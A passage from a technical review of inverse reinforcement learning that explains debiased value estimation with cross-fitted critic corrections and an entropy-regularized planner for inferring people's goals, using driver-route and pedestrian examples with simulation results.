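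The method has to measure the critic's errors on data that wasn't used to fit the critic. The fitting procedure makes the relevant averages exactly zero on the training data, so the correction would be zero there however wrong the critic was. To use all of the data, the method splits it in two, fits the critic on one half and corrects it on the other. This version of the paper includes only preliminary simulations.

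### Debiased inverse reinforcement learning

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, December 2025, revised November 2026) extends these corrections to rewards that need not be a weighted sum of known features. It first treats the log probability of each action as its reward. For the driver who takes the safe route 73% of the time, the rewards for the two routes are log 0.73 = −0.31 and log 0.27 = −1.31. They differ by 1, which is the true value gap when β = 1.

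This also works for decisions with several steps. The log probabilities of the person's choices generally aren't their actual rewards, but using them as rewards shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. The difference in value between two policies is therefore correct, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Interpreting the choices doesn't require a planner, although comparing policies still requires value estimates.

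To estimate the value of a policy, the researchers start with a critic's estimate and add the critic's Bellman errors on other data. They weight each error by how often the policy would reach that state and action, relative to how often the recorded people did. The errors keep their signs, which avoids the problem with average Bellman error. In the earlier example of a 100-step route whose Bellman errors all have the same sign, the correction removes the full value error of 10. A further term corrects for errors in the estimated choice probabilities.

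The bias that remains after correction depends on products and squares of the separate errors. The theory requires the error in the log choice probabilities to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of recorded sequences of choices. At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, which is much easier to achieve than the 0.01 an uncorrected estimate would need.

In simulations with two state variables and four actions, the correction helped most when there was plenty of data. For the value of a fixed policy, the results were:

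| Recorded sequences | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |

The correction barely changed the random variation in the estimates. At 2,500 sequences, this variation was larger than the bias, so the overall error hardly improved. At 10,000 sequences, the correction cut the overall error nearly in half.

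The softmax model also affects what the results mean. Van der Laan and colleagues used 731 illnesses from a 1987 survey to estimate the effect of barring people from seeing a doctor during the first three days. Discounted visits fell by about 0.22, and the estimated value rose by 0.38 with γ = 0.9. The rise in value seems odd, because people were already free not to see a doctor on those days.

The route example suggests an explanation. Banning the short route raises the driver's average reward by this measure from −0.58 to −0.31, because the measure leaves out any hidden reasons for taking it. The driver took the short route on 27% of trips. If those choices were mistakes, the ban helps. If there were good reasons that the data don't show, such as an errand on the way, the ban makes the driver worse off by 0.31. The choices look the same in both cases, so we can't tell which is true by correcting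 the value estimates.

All three papers on orthogonal moments assume that people choose according to the softmax model, that people understand how the world changes, and that the discount factor is known. If a driver underestimates the chance of ice, the corrections will give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. Predicting behavior in an environment with different transitions requires a further assumption, such as a known reward for one action in every state.

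The corrections also depend on people having tried the relevant actions. If they chose a road 1% of the time, each record of it gets a weight of about 100 when evaluating a policy that always takes it. If nobody ever chose it, the records can't be used to correct the critic's estimate for that road. Since the method removes only small errors, it may not help much if the planner misses a major hazard.

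### A planner that expects detours

An inference system can also rely too heavily on one plan. A softmax over ordinary action values allows for a mistake in the person's current action but assumes they will act perfectly afterward. The system can therefore treat a reasonable detour as strong evidence that the person wants something else.

Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration*, build a planner that considers many ways of reaching a goal. Point-based value iteration is an offline method for POMDPs that computes values at a selected set of beliefs. The usual version gives each future belief the value of its best action. Their version instead uses

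V(b) = λ × log Σ exp(Q(b, a)/λ)

where the sum is over all actions and λ, the temperature, plays the role of 1/β. A small λ makes this almost the same as the maximum, while a larger one gives more credit to beliefs with several good actions.

Suppose a person can reach a goal by going right, which leads to a single path worth −10, or up, which leads to a choice of five paths worth −11 each. With λ = 1, an ordinary planner gives a 27% probability that the person goes up. The entropy-regularized planner assigns that option a value of −11 + log 5 ≈ −9.4, which raises the probability to 65%.

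The researchers tested how well both planners could infer a person's goal. In a gridworld with two possible goals, they generated 1,000 trajectories from ordinary planner policies that took a random action half the time. Each system saw only the first five steps of each trajectory. The baseline applied a softmax to the ordinary planner's values. At low temperatures, the new planner identified the goal more accurately than the baseline, with more true positives and fewer false positives. At high temperatures, both systems could only guess.

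The difference was larger in a second test, in which the system inferred from ten steps whether a pedestrian cared about being hit by a car. A careless pedestrian should keep walking, so after the pedestrian hesitated briefly, the baseline gave a very low probability to carelessness. If a careful pedestrian pauses half the time and the baseline assigns a 0.7% chance to a careless one pausing, a single pause multiplies the odds that the pedestrian is careful by about 70.

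These results appear only in plots, without numerical accuracies, and the advantage held only at some temperatures. Some of the improvement could also come from a second difference between the planners. At each belief, the ordinary planner keeps only the result for the best action, while the new one keeps and updates values for every action, which could give it better estimates of actions the ordinary planner neglects. The experiments didn't test the effect of this difference separately.

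Entropy regularization can also introduce an error. If two roads are equally fast but one leads to ten onward routes and the other to two, the planner rates the first higher by λ × log 5, or 1.6 minutes with λ = 1. This difference is correct if the driver benefits from having more routes, for example because their errands change. If the driver only wants to arrive and sometimes takes a wrong turn, the difference is a bias, much like that of a critic that overvalues actions with many options.

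Delecki and colleagues also tested the planner with a wrong model. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors. The planners used a model in which the agent hears correctly 85% of the time. When the true figure was 60%, the new planner's average return was up to 22.6 points higher, because it relied less on the model, although it didn't correct it. At 90%, it had no advantage. The researchers picked the best of 30 temperatures for each comparison, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less.

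### Applying each method to the same planner

Suppose the planner that counts half the harm estimates a harm of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over that uncertainty raises the inferred weight from 5 to about 5.15, slightly farther from the true 2.5. The uncertainty makes the predicted choices more random, so the system has to infer an even more cautious driver to explain why the driver takes the safe route 73% of the time. A wider distribution that included the true harm of 2 would at least make the system less confident.

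The entropy-regularized planner still infers a weight of 5 because neither route involves later choices for it to treat differently. Only the orthogonal correction brings the inferred weight close to the true one, and it needs independent records of ice. Worst-case robust methods can limit the damage without such records, but they don't estimate the error.

If the planner's estimates are unbiased but noisy, shrinking and averaging them works better than an orthogonal correction, because attenuation depends on the square of the noise and the correction removes only errors proportional to the noise. If the noise comes from simulating the person's choices, inverse binomial sampling can also help.
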